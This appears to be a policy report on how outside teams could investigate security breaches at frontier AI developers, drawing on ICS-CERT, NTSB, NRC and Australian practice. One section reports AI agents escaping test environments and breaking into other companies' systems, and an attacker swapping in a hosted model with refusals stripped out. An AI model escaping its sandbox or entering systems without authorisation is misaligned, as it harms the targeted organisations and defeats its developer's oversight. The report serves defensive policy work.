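# On-site incident response for security breaches at frontier AI developers

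## Security breaches at AI developers and who responds to them now

Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a security breach. Most large companies have staff who do it, and many also keep a contract with a specialist firm. Like other firms, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have email, payroll and customer accounts that criminals want. But they also hold AI models that a foreign government might want to steal, and in 2026 some of them had to investigate intrusions by their own models.

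In on-site incident response, a team from outside a company comes to its premises and works with its systems. Such teams exist for power grids, water treatment and other critical infrastructure. As of December 2026, no standing team for AI developers is publicly known.

### What a developer has to protect

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model without its developer knowing. The developer cannot recall stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead. It also warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. Some safeguards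 are refusals learned in training, which further training can remove. Others are filters and account bans on the developer's servers, which do not apply to a copy run elsewhere.

Training code and research notes come next. They explain how to build such a model, which is very valuable to a rival with its own hardware, and employees discuss them all day in chat. Unreleased models are also a target, since an outsider who only uses one has already breached the company's limits. Customer data includes the text and files people send to a model, billing records, and the digital keys that connect the model to other software.

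AI developers tend to keep model weights on computing clusters that may belong to a cloud provider, code in repositories, and customer records in business software from other vendors. A break-in at one of these systems proves little about the others, so much of an investigation is spent finding out how far the intruder got.

### How responders work through a breach

First, someone has to notice the breach, through an alarm, a customer's complaint or a call from a journalist. Responders then work out which machines and accounts are affected and contain the breach by cutting off the attacker's access or stopping the harmful activity. At the same time, they preserve evidence by copying logs, disks and memory before anyone changes or deletes them. They then investigate, remove whatever the attacker left behind, restore normal operations and review what went wrong, though these stages usually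 overlap considerably.

Responders may have to choose between stopping an intruder and preserving evidence. Switching off a machine stops the intruder at once but wipes the machine's working memory, which may hold the only trace of what the intruder ran. Leaving it on preserves that trace but may let the intruder keep copying data. If the case may reach court, responders also need a chain of custody, which is a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.

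American practice separates asset response, which helps the victim find, stop and repair the breach, from threat response, which identifies and pursues the attacker. Law enforcement usually handles threat response. A company can therefore get good help with repairs without learning who broke in.

### Four kinds of breach

The best-known outside intrusion at a frontier developer was at OpenAI in 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), which relays reporting by the New York Times. Executives told staff in April 2023 and also informed the board, but did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

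OpenAI did not alert the FBI or any other law enforcement body, and the hacker apparently had no ties to a foreign government, according to Fortune (2024). Police and intelligence services, which OpenAI did not consult, are better placed than a private company to judge who an attacker works for. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, about fifteen months after OpenAI's staff did.

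Even establishing that a new intrusion has happened can be hard, because thieves can sell the same files twice and a buyer cannot easily tell an old theft from a new one. In September 2026, someone offered code from the French developer Mistral for sale. The company denied a fresh breach, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) noted that the material closely resembled a leak from May.

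Insiders already have access, so they can steal information without breaking in. In 2024 the US Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. The trade secrets concerned the infrastructure used to train models, not the model weights.

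The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 falls somewhere between an intrusion and misuse by an insider. Anthropic, the model's developer, had announced that it would let a limited number of companies test it. Bloomberg reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private Discord group had gained access on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that member's access and guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

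The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web, which also reported Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond one vendor's environment. *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a Reuters story in Arab News, says the users had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which doesn't establish whether its own monitoring had noticed anything first. To reconstruct the episode fully, an investigator would want records from Anthropic, the vendor and Mercor, but Anthropic controls only its own.

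Tampering means changing a model or its data, and the victim may lose nothing. The clearest recent example comes from Prime Intellect, an infrastructure company that sells access to open models. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an attacker replaced the company's hosted copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 8 to 10 November 2026. The attacker substituted public weights that someone had modified to reduce or remove refusals, and the rest of the set-up stayed the same. The substitute refused almost nothing on safety benchmarks, but when Prime Intellect tested it on two capability benchmarks, the scores were unchanged. A customer who checked only the quality of the answers would therefore have seen nothing wrong. Replacing a closed model this way would be harder, because the attacker would need to alter the developer's own weights or already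 have a copy of them.

The last kind of breach has no outside attacker. It happens when an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, goes beyond the limits its developer set. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports escapes from internal testing at Anthropic as well. By September Anthropic had found a fourth case of its model entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

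Here the attack came from the developer and the victim is another company, so both companies have evidence. Investigators also have the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, actions and results in one run. Human attackers seldom leave such a record. The developer holds the transcript and has a stake in the investigation's findings.

After the Hugging Face attack, Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, said that laboratories and government evaluators needed capabilities to contain and monitor such escapes and to warn those affected. "None exist today," she added, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. This was one expert's reaction in the first hours, but nobody has since announced a standing service to provide these capabilities.

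### The public record on stolen weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No public report of a confirmed theft from a frontier developer's own systems has appeared in the year since. Weights have leaked in other ways, as in 2023, when copies of Meta's first LLaMA model spread online after the company had given the model to selected researchers.

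In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software. The agents took less than 12 hours, after Cathedral's human researchers had tried for days and failed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that, according to Anthropic, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, but no source code or model weights. The same month, criminals stole datasets and other AI-related data from Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to other companies. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) does not list weights among the losses, although "AI-related data" could include them.

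The most publicized theft claims of 2026 concern distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays allegations that two Chinese companies did this to OpenAI's flagship model. The allegations rest largely on anonymous sources, with no published logs or account records to support them. Even if they are true, the weights never left OpenAI. The companies would have copied the model's capabilities through ordinary requests, and the evidence would be in account records.

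The empty record offers little reassurance. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, grades the protection of model weights on a five-level scale, and the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic's own August risk report is firmer evidence. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the company acknowledged in that report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

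An intruder skilled enough to copy a frontier AI developer's model weights may also be able to avoid detection. A company that did notice the theft might keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a lesser loss in 2023. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that no weights have been stolen.

### Who responds today

A developer's in-house staff respond first and see the most. They know which connections are normal, hold the logs, and can close an account without asking anyone. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it had done, which would have broken the rules of the company's programme for outside security testers. The only people who can check claims in a dispute like this work for one of the two parties.

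Hired forensic firms have experience from other break-ins. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the investigators attributed the first of Fireworks' two October breaches to a well-known criminal group. An in-house team that had never dealt with that group would struggle to identify it. But a hired firm sees only what its client shows it, and normally reports only to that client.

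Cloud providers own the machines on which much of this computing runs. They can see which accounts started which jobs, and how much data moved and when, but they can generally see little of what a customer's staff did inside a rented machine, or why. In the second Fireworks breach, attackers first compromised a provider that hosted the company's research and development machines, then used it to reach those machines and run their own workload. The evidence would therefore be split, with traces of the entry at the provider and traces of the damage at Fireworks.

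Unlike private responders, police can compel third parties to hand over records, seize servers and make arrests. They can also compare evidence from victims who don't know of each other. They do not usually repair the damage, and they learn of a breach only when someone reports it, unless they come across the attacker another way.

Government cyber agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, are more involved in the repair work. Governments also have classified knowledge of how state hackers operate. Free Press Journal reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wants the companies to have access to this knowledge and to specialist government expertise. Unless a law requires a report, companies have often decided for themselves whether to tell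 an agency about a breach. Anthropic told federal authorities about the Cathedral intrusion, according to *Anthropic 确认其内部系统遭访问* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI did not tell any law enforcement body about its breach in 2023.

### Why being there could matter

Outside responders can now provide most of their help remotely. They have the client install collection software or send its logs, then analyse the data from their own offices. This is quick, costs less than travel, and is often enough for a breach of rented cloud machines. Travelling to a developer's headquarters does not give responders physical access to a cluster in a data centre several states away.

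Rosen argues that stronger protection would require companies to isolate their systems from external networks and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. If developers follow that advice, remote responders will be unable to reach the most important systems, and someone will have to go to the hardware in person.

The network may also be unsafe to use. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 had access to the company's messaging systems, and Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's Slack messages and meeting transcripts. Responders who plan a containment over the same channels risk revealing their plans to the intruder. A separate phone line or chat service solves part of this problem, but opening a new remote connection into a network that an attacker still occupies creates another access point to secure.

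Interviews are a weaker reason to travel, since investigators can hold most of them by video. Being on site helps when the suspect may be an employee or contractor, because the investigator does not yet know whose description of the systems to trust. The investigator would rather watch an administrator pull the access records than receive them by email.

Some evidence must stay in the building. Copying weights to a forensic laboratory would create a second target for thieves, and logs can contain customers' text and working credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that after the July attack, the company ran its forensic analysis with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own infrastructure, so none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company's environment. An analyst could follow a rule like that from elsewhere by using a locked-down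 remote screen. If the weights are on a cluster with no outside connection, however, remote access is impossible and the analyst would have to work on site.

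## How on-site teams respond to attacks on industrial control systems

An industrial control system is a set of computers that runs a physical process, such as a power grid, a pipeline or a water treatment plant. In November 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security launched the Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team, or ICS-CERT, to help the owners of these systems after a cyberattack. The team did much of its work from a laboratory in Idaho but sometimes sent people to the site. It published a short account of each of its first 17 visits.

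ICS-CERT's job was asset response. It worked out how far an intruder had got and told the owner how to recover, but left the owner to do the work. It also collected details of the attackers' methods to share with other owners and other parts of the government.

### One deployment, step by step

In 2010 ICS-CERT sent a team to an energy company after a spear-phishing attack, which uses fraudulent emails tailored to particular employees. ICS-CERT's summary report for 2009 to 2011 describes the visit without naming the company. Other ICS-CERT publications explain the usual procedure.

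Every visit required a request from the owner and an incident that met certain thresholds, which the summary report does not define. ICS-CERT's leaflet for owners, *Preparing for Cyber Incident Analysis*, lists what to have ready for outside responders: the affected network addresses, how staff noticed the problem, whether the activity is continuing, any effect on the control systems, and the kind of help the company wants. It also tells owners to keep an up-to-date map of their network.

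The next step was to decide the scope of the work, starting with whether anyone needed to travel. Owners could often send disks, log files and suspicious programs to the laboratory instead. According to ICS-CERT (2014), its analysts worked remotely when possible and travelled when they had to examine the owner's network directly.

Responders who travel to a victim's site bring a fly-away kit, a set of portable forensic equipment that is kept packed. Garland Technology, which sells equipment for these kits, describes hardware with enough computing power to provide basic security monitoring at a plant for months. Many owners need this because they have little monitoring of their own.

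On arrival, the team did triage, deciding what to examine first. On all 17 visits it reviewed the network's layout, especially the connections between the office computers and the control systems. It also checked what the owner was logging and interviewed staff about their normal procedures.

Owners do not always know what equipment they have. A witness at a congressional hearing described a response team that asked a pipeline operator how many open ports (points where its computers accept network connections) it had. The operator pointed to the equipment in the room, all of which belonged to its office network (House Homeland Security Committee, *The World's First Digital Weapon*, 2025). The story is second-hand and several years old, but it illustrates why a team might want to walk around the plant.

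At the energy company, the team studied live and past network traffic. The company's logs showed that some computers had looked up internet domains known to belong to attackers, and the team used these records to select 11 drives for analysis. Without the logs, the team would have had to guess which computers to examine.

Responders normally work from a disk image, an exact copy of a drive that preserves the dates on its files. ICS-CERT told owners to copy memory and disks before switching a machine off. It also warned them not to run antivirus software or install updates after an intrusion. A scan changes the file dates that investigators use to build a timeline, and an update can overwrite traces of the attacker's software.

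Analysis of the 11 drives revealed signs of a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence, along with malicious software made specifically for this victim. The evidence also matched a known, sophisticated attacker. ICS-CERT concluded that the intruder had very probably copied data out of the network.

ICS-CERT then gave the company a long list of indicators, which are traces such as file names and network addresses that reveal the same attacker on other machines. The company could use them to find and remove whatever remained. ICS-CERT also routinely warned other owners without naming the victim, using cover names such as "Energy 2" for the organisations it had helped. Federal law let owners keep the information they submitted from public disclosure and regulatory use.

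### What the first 17 visits found

Eight of the 17 visits were to energy companies, three to water utilities, two to factories, two to government facilities, one to a nuclear organisation and one to a chemical company. ICS-CERT found sophisticated attackers involved in 11 of the incidents, and seven began with spear-phishing.

Most of the successful intrusions that ICS-CERT investigated were on office networks. It identified no intrusion directly into a control network, and it thought that the sophisticated attackers mainly wanted to steal data. The clearest exception was a factory infected with Stuxnet, the first malicious software written to attack industrial control systems. The team found Stuxnet on every engineering workstation and on several other machines connected to the control network. ICS-CERT presumably did not count this as a direct intrusion because Stuxnet spreads by itself.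 The team designed a removal process with the factory's owner and confirmed that the infection was gone before the team left.

Five visits found no sign of a successful attack, and a sixth found no targeted activity. In 2011 a water utility feared that an intruder had logged in from abroad and caused a pump to fail. Interviews established that the user was authorised and travelling abroad, and the logs contained no evidence of an intrusion. The case had attracted media attention, so ICS-CERT later published a report on it in coordination with the utility. An AI developer might value a similar finding after a false claim of theft, since outsiders would have more reason to believe it than the company's own denial.

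Some owners had already contained the attack when the ICS-CERT team arrived. One energy company had detected the intrusion, watched the attacker take data and closed off the access. ICS-CERT checked that the containment covered the attacker's likely ways of getting back in, and used indicators from known attackers to look for gaps.

Evidence was often missing, though ICS-CERT did not count the cases. Many organisations logged too little to provide useful data. In some cases, staff made disk images so long after the event that the computers had overwritten important dates, and the laboratory could not establish a reliable timeline. At one factory, the team suspected that a sophisticated attacker had stolen data but could not confirm it because the logs did not exist.

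In the 2014 fiscal year, ICS-CERT recorded the attacker's method of entry as unknown in 94 of 245 incidents, or 38 per cent. Missing logs probably explain some of these cases, though others may have received little investigation.

The team also could not finish its work on two visits. At the chemical company, it found that an attacker had compromised several machines and uploaded tools. It advised the company to keep removing the attacker and assessing the full extent of the compromise, which was therefore still unknown when the visit ended.

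At the nuclear organisation, an employee picked up malware from an instructor's USB drive at an industry event, and it spread to more than 100 computers. Other people in the industry had used the same drive. ICS-CERT asked the instructor for a list of attendees so it could warn them, but he declined and said he would contact them himself. The team could not verify that he did.

In five of the 17 cases, the owner learned of the breach from someone else. Outside organisations alerted three owners, and hired consultants or contractors discovered the problem at two more. ICS-CERT judged that in 12 of the 17 cases, ordinary precautions, such as limits on logins and firewalls between parts of the network, could have deterred the attack, sped up detection or reduced the damage.

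### Many reports and few visits

The number of incident reports rose quickly, but the number of visits did not. These are ICS-CERT's figures by calendar year:

| Year | Incidents reported | On-site visits |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2009 | 9 | 2 |
| 2010 | 41 | 8 |
| 2011 | 198 | 7 |
| 2012 | 138 | 6 |
| 2013 | 256 | 4 |
| 2014 | 232 | 6 |
| 2015 | 303 | 4 |
| 2016 | 222 | 2 |

Altogether, ICS-CERT made 39 visits for 1,399 reports, or slightly under 3 per cent. Its fiscal-year figures differ somewhat (seven visits in 2013, for example) but show the same pattern.

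Many reports did not call for a visit. ICS-CERT confirmed only four of the nine reports from 2009 as incidents. In 2011, 81 reports came from the water sector and another 49 involved several sectors, largely because independent researchers had found control equipment exposed to the internet. The owner of an exposed device needs a phone call, but the exposure does not necessarily mean that anyone has broken in.

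The sector with the most reports also changed over time. Energy led in 2010 with 18 of the 41 reports, and in the 2014 fiscal year with 79 of 245. Manufacturing then led with 97 in the 2015 fiscal year and 63 in 2016. Most reports came from someone other than the victim. ICS-CERT (2015) attributed 61 per cent of that fiscal year's reports to other federal bodies and only 12 per cent to the owners of the affected systems.

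Technology reduced the need to travel. In 2014 ICS-CERT finished a system that let its analysts search an owner's network from the laboratory once someone had installed equipment at the site, which allowed them to spend several weeks on a case. Staffing may have been another limit, since only about two dozen analysts and incident handlers worked on the watch floors that received reports and coordinated the response. The published tables do not include requests that ICS-CERT turned down, so they cannot be used to measure unmet demand.

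### The visit to Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, power companies in Ukraine suffered outages affecting many customers. The United States sent a team from ICS-CERT, the Department of Energy, the FBI and US-CERT, which handled ordinary computer networks for Homeland Security. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, also took part. ICS-CERT (2016) wrote that the Ukrainian government worked "closely and openly" with the team.

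Even so, the team depended heavily on what people told it. According to ICS-CERT's public alert of February 2016, the account of the attack came from interviews with staff and managers at six Ukrainian organisations, and the team had not been able to review the technical evidence independently. Interviewees described intruders who took remote control of equipment and opened circuit breakers. Separate interviews and some documents supported this account.

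American and Ukrainian analysts examined malicious software from the incident together. The Americans confirmed that a version of BlackEnergy had been present, but could not establish from the material they received that it had caused the outage. ICS-CERT's 2016 review still reported no confirmed causal link, but called the event the first known cyberattack with a physical impact on a power grid. Both can be true because the attackers could have cut the power by hand whether or not BlackEnergy had helped them get in.

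The interviews provided enough information for useful warnings, and in spring 2016 ICS-CERT and the FBI briefed infrastructure owners in eight American cities on the attackers' methods and how to defend against them. The interviews were weaker evidence of which tool had done what, because determining that depends on logs and disks.

### The merged team

US-CERT had also been sending people to victims. For example, Andy Ozment, then the assistant secretary responsible for cybersecurity, told Congress that US-CERT joined the Secret Service and the FBI in providing on-site technical help after attackers flooded American banks with internet traffic in 2012 and 2013 (Ozment, 2015, *Statement for the Record*).

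The division between the two teams made less sense when an intruder got in through office email and might move on to the plant. The teams made a joint visit to an oil and gas company in 2010, and in 2016 the department merged their response work into the Hunt and Incident Response Team (HIRT). "Hunt" means searching a network for intruders before anyone has reported an incident.

HIRT went on site free of charge when a victim asked, according to *September 12, 2018 Onsite Cybersecurity Incident Assistance from DHS*, a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre. The team's clients included private companies, government bodies and universities. Brian Draper, a senior analyst on the team, described its methods in a September 2018 briefing.

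*DHS Hunt and Incident Response Team* (Draper, 2018) describes four ways the team could help. It could give remote advice, send advisers without technical equipment, install equipment and analyse the results remotely, or send both equipment and analysts. A review of the risks determined how much of the network the team would examine. A scoring system ranked incidents by factors such as the effect on operations, the type of attacker, the difficulty of recovery and the potential harm to other sectors.

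Private firms sell a similar service to industrial companies. Dragos' *OT Incident Response Services* advertises initial contact within an hour and arrival on site within 48 hours for customers who already use the company's monitoring products. For other sites, Dragos promises only its best effort. These are the vendor's own claims. Customers authorise the work in advance so that they don't have to negotiate a contract during an emergency, and doing the same would save an AI developer time.

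HIRT's work later passed to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose capacity has changed since.

### How well the model fits an AI developer

A water utility cannot simply stop treating water while investigators work. *Developing an Industrial Control Systems Cybersecurity Incident Response Capability* (2009), a guide for plant owners, warns that standard office IT fixes can be disastrous in a control system. Even a security update may take months to test. One electric utility had ICS-CERT visit during a scheduled outage.

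An AI developer can stop its systems more freely than a power plant operator can. It can halt a training run and later resume from the last saved copy of the weights, but it loses time and pays for idle hardware. Cutting off customers costs more, and some of them may rely on the model for important work. But the developer may be able to move the service to other machines while investigators examine the suspect ones. Containment should therefore usually be easier than in a power plant, as long as responders first save the contents of the machines' memory.

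Unusual equipment is a problem at both industrial sites and frontier AI developers, for different reasons. A control-system product may have only tens or hundreds of customers and remain in use for 20 years or more. The guide suggests that owners treat the vendor's technical staff as part of the response team if necessary, and agree on the terms beforehand.

AI clusters use many parts that experienced responders will recognise, including common operating systems and networking equipment, but the software that runs training jobs and controls access to the weights is often the developer's own. Responders then cannot ask an independent vendor to explain it, because the people who built it work for the victim. The software may also change often, so what a team learns on one visit could soon be out of date.

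ICS-CERT got many of its specialists from elsewhere in government. In 2016, most of its staff were employees of the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, and another national laboratory helped analyse malicious software. Gipson (2022) told Congress that the Idaho laboratory was still providing control-system experts for federal responses.

The same department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it has people who understand big computing clusters. But those who know how a frontier model is trained and served mostly work for the developers and their cloud providers. Borrowing them would be awkward, since an expert from one developer would be entering a competitor's premises.

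Stealing model weights also does a different kind of harm from damaging physical equipment. People notice when equipment stops working, and equipment failures led to two of the first 17 visits. In Ukraine, operators could describe what they had seen happen to the grid. When an intruder copies model weights, the originals stay in place and everything keeps working, so there may be no witness to interview. Responders can prevent all the damage at a power plant if they remove the intruder in time, but removing an intruder who has already copied the weights protects only what has not been taken. An escaped AI agent is more like the intruder at the power plant, because responders can still stop what it is doing.

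However, most of the successful intrusions that ICS-CERT investigated in its early years were on office networks, where the attackers were usually after data. This makes its experience more relevant to AI developers, who also have data to protect, including model weights. Even at the energy company, where the team had useful logs and 11 drives, it could say only that theft was highly likely. A developer that wants a firmer answer about whether its weights were stolen will need to have been logging access to them before the breach.

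An AI developer would probably also resemble the energy company that had contained its intrusion before ICS-CERT arrived. Its security staff would be capable and would need little basic advice about firewalls. A visiting team would be most useful for knowing about attacks on other organisations and for independently checking the containment.

Anonymous warnings would be harder to arrange for frontier AI developers because there are only a few of them. The United States has so many power companies that a cover name such as "Energy 2" reveals very little, but a warning that described an AI developer's affected software in enough detail to be useful could easily identify the victim. A response team could send the technical details privately to the other developers, but they are competitors and would be the most likely to recognise the victim.

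## Investigators who can enter without an invitation

ICS-CERT visited only when an owner asked for help. The law gives investigators of plane crashes and nuclear accidents access whether or not the company agrees. Australia goes further for cyberattacks by letting its government take over part of a company's response. The United States had a board that reviewed major cyberattacks, but it could only ask for evidence.

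### Crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents, including plane crashes and pipeline failures. According to an archived NTSB description, the board is independent of the Department of Transportation because it often has to examine whether the department helped cause an accident.

After a major accident, the NTSB sends a go-team of investigators whose skills match the case. The team leaves within two hours, according to *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007), an article in the aviation trade publication AIN.

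The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section lets NTSB investigators with credentials and a written notice enter the property where an accident happened and do anything necessary to investigate it. They may also inspect related records during reasonable hours. The NTSB alone decides which tests to run, who runs them and who watches. After a plane crash, nobody may move the wreckage except as the NTSB's regulations allow. If a company refuses to hand over evidence, the NTSB can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

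In 2024 Congress gave the NTSB a further power to demand data from operators, manufacturers and their suppliers. The agency can require any recording relevant to an accident, the information needed to read it, and the design data needed to run its own simulations. Someone investigating a breach at an AI developer would need a similar power. The recordings would be transcripts and access logs, and the developer would have to explain any custom log formats. To reproduce what an agent did, the investigator would also need to run the same model in a copy of the same environment.

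The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every aircraft and locomotive. It has about 400 staff for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to its publication *The Party System*. It therefore invites organisations with relevant expertise to join the fact-finding as "parties". NTSB guidance (2024) lists operators, manufacturers, unions and emergency responders as typical parties. Their experts work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator.

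Only the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, has a legal right to be a party. Everyone else participates at the NTSB's discretion, and the NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone pursuing a legal claim. Parties pay their own costs. They help collect the facts, but the Board alone decides the probable cause.

Under a similar system, an AI developer's engineers could explain their software to investigators without writing the conclusions. They could still steer the investigation, because they would know far more about the software than anyone else present. In a crash investigation, the airline and the manufacturer each have a reason to correct the other's account. The cloud provider, or a company that the AI developer's agent had attacked, could correct some of the developer's account, but neither would know how the model was trained.

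Federal law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's regulations apply this rule to the Board's analysis and finding of probable cause, but allow courts to admit the investigators' factual reports as evidence.

If an event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. Stealing model weights is a crime, so a body with the NTSB's rules would lose the lead once the theft became clear. An escape by an AI agent is closer to an accident. The attack on Hugging Face prompted a call to give investigators NTSB-level access at OpenAI.

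### Which event brings which team

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear reactors. Its regulations require owners to give its inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and some inspectors work at the plants full time. Because the NRC already has the right to enter, after an incident it decides what kind of team to send.

The NRC's incident investigation directive (2023) provides for three levels of investigation, including special inspections, which may involve a single expert, and augmented inspection teams, which handle more serious events. Both draw mainly on staff from the NRC's regional office, and their members may have inspected the plant before.

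An incident investigation team handles the most serious events and reports directly to the NRC's top staff official. As far as possible, its members must have had no significant role in licensing or inspecting the plant, because the team also examines whether the agency itself acted properly. For an event of extraordinary safety significance, NRC's *Accident Investigation* provides for a separate group that reports to the commissioners.

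To choose the level of response after a reactor fault, analysts estimate the probability that the event would have led to core damage, given the equipment out of action at the time. Under the NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), the response ranges from no extra inspection when the probability is below one in a million to an incident investigation team when it is above one in a thousand. The ranges for the teams overlap so that managers can allow for uncertainty.

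This calculation doesn't work well for break-ins and sabotage, so the NRC uses a list of triggers instead. Some of them are:

| Security event | Team to consider |
|---|---|
| Someone intrudes into the protected area | Incident investigation team |
| Tampering disrupts the plant's operations | Incident investigation team |
| The plant confirms tampering with significant safety or security equipment | Augmented inspection team |
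| Controls against theft of nuclear material fail repeatedly | Augmented inspection team |
| The plant cannot find an item containing nuclear material, such as a fuel rod | Special inspection |
| The plant rules out tampering, but the NRC needs to check that conclusion | Special inspection |

A list like this would suit AI developers, since nobody has an accepted way to calculate how close a breach came to disaster. An intruder on the systems that store model weights could trigger a visit from the largest team. If a developer found signs of an intrusion but concluded that nobody had copied the weights, a smaller team could check that conclusion.

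Even a detailed list leaves room for disagreement. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2023) recommended a better-defined screening process with examples of reactor safety and security events. The NRC has since arranged to review its system's effectiveness every five years, starting in January 2025.

An incident investigation team starts work only after others have dealt with the emergency and the plant is safe, secure and stable, so evidence could disappear before the team arrives. To prevent this, the NRC can get the owner to commit in writing to preserving data, leaving failed equipment alone and not restarting the plant without the NRC's agreement. The team leader then controls a list of quarantined equipment and can release items when safety requires it.

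The team has 45 days to report unless it gets an extension. The NRC checks the report for classified or sensitive information, then publishes it. The owner can comment on the final report, but the directive gives the owner no right to remove findings. The team does not decide whether the owner broke the rules or when the plant can restart, though the NRC may use the team's facts when considering a restart.

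### Australia's power to step in

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, offers free technical help with cyberattacks at any hour, according to its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024-25 factsheet for critical infrastructure* (2025). Companies can decline this help, but since December 2021 the government has also had compulsory powers under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act.

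Under the current text of the Act (Parliament of Australia, 2026), the government can demand information from a company, direct it to do or stop doing something, or have the directorate act on the company's computers. The 2024 amendments extended the first two powers to other serious incidents, such as physical ones, but left the third limited to cyberattacks.

To use any of these powers, the home affairs minister must normally be satisfied that an incident affects critical infrastructure and may seriously harm national security, defence, or social or economic stability. The minister must also conclude that no existing regulatory system could deal with it effectively.

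The minister can give a company orders only after finding it "unwilling or unable" to take all reasonable steps. The order must also be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. An intervention has to meet similar tests, and the minister must conclude that orders to the company would not work. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree to the intervention.

The directorate can then do the specific things the minister has authorised, which may include altering the company's computers, copying or deleting data, installing analysis software, disconnecting machines, and taking equipment away. It may not attack the intruder in return.

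The minister must show the company a draft and give it 24 hours to respond, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. An intruder could copy a lot of data in that time, so the minister would probably use this exception. In an emergency, the two other ministers can agree orally and record their agreement in writing within 48 hours.

CISC's *Government Assistance*, an official guide to the powers, calls intervention an absolute last resort. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees what the directorate does, and the minister gives Parliament annual statistics. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, a parliamentary committee also receives a written report when the government uses a power in a cyber incident, but companies cannot challenge these decisions under Australia's main judicial review statute. No intervention is publicly known, so nobody outside government can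 judge how well one would work.

Another part of the Act could help with missing evidence. The government can require regular technical reports from companies whose infrastructure it has declared nationally significant. If a company cannot produce them, the government can make it install software that sends data to the directorate. The data may not include personal information, and in most cases courts cannot admit it as evidence against the company. If an AI developer had to keep and send similar records, they would be less likely to go missing before investigators arrived.

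However, the Act may not cover AI developers. In *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, Slay (2026) found that the Act did not explicitly address AI risks, and that most respondents thought it was not equipped for emerging threats. Many of those she consulted wanted it extended to AI services and the largest cloud providers. She recommended letting ministers intervene earlier.

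Even if the Act did cover AI developers, the "unwilling or unable" test would rule out many cases. A frontier developer with a capable security team could show that it was taking all reasonable steps, even though nobody outside the company could check its findings. Because the power to intervene is meant for companies that are failing to respond, it would do little to help verify the account of one that seemed to be responding well.

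### A board that could only ask

President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity led to the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and private companies. The board reviewed major incidents afterwards and did not help to stop them. It could not compel anyone to provide documents or testimony. Australia has since created a similar board, and the *Cyber Security Act 2024* lets its chair require certain organisations to produce documents.

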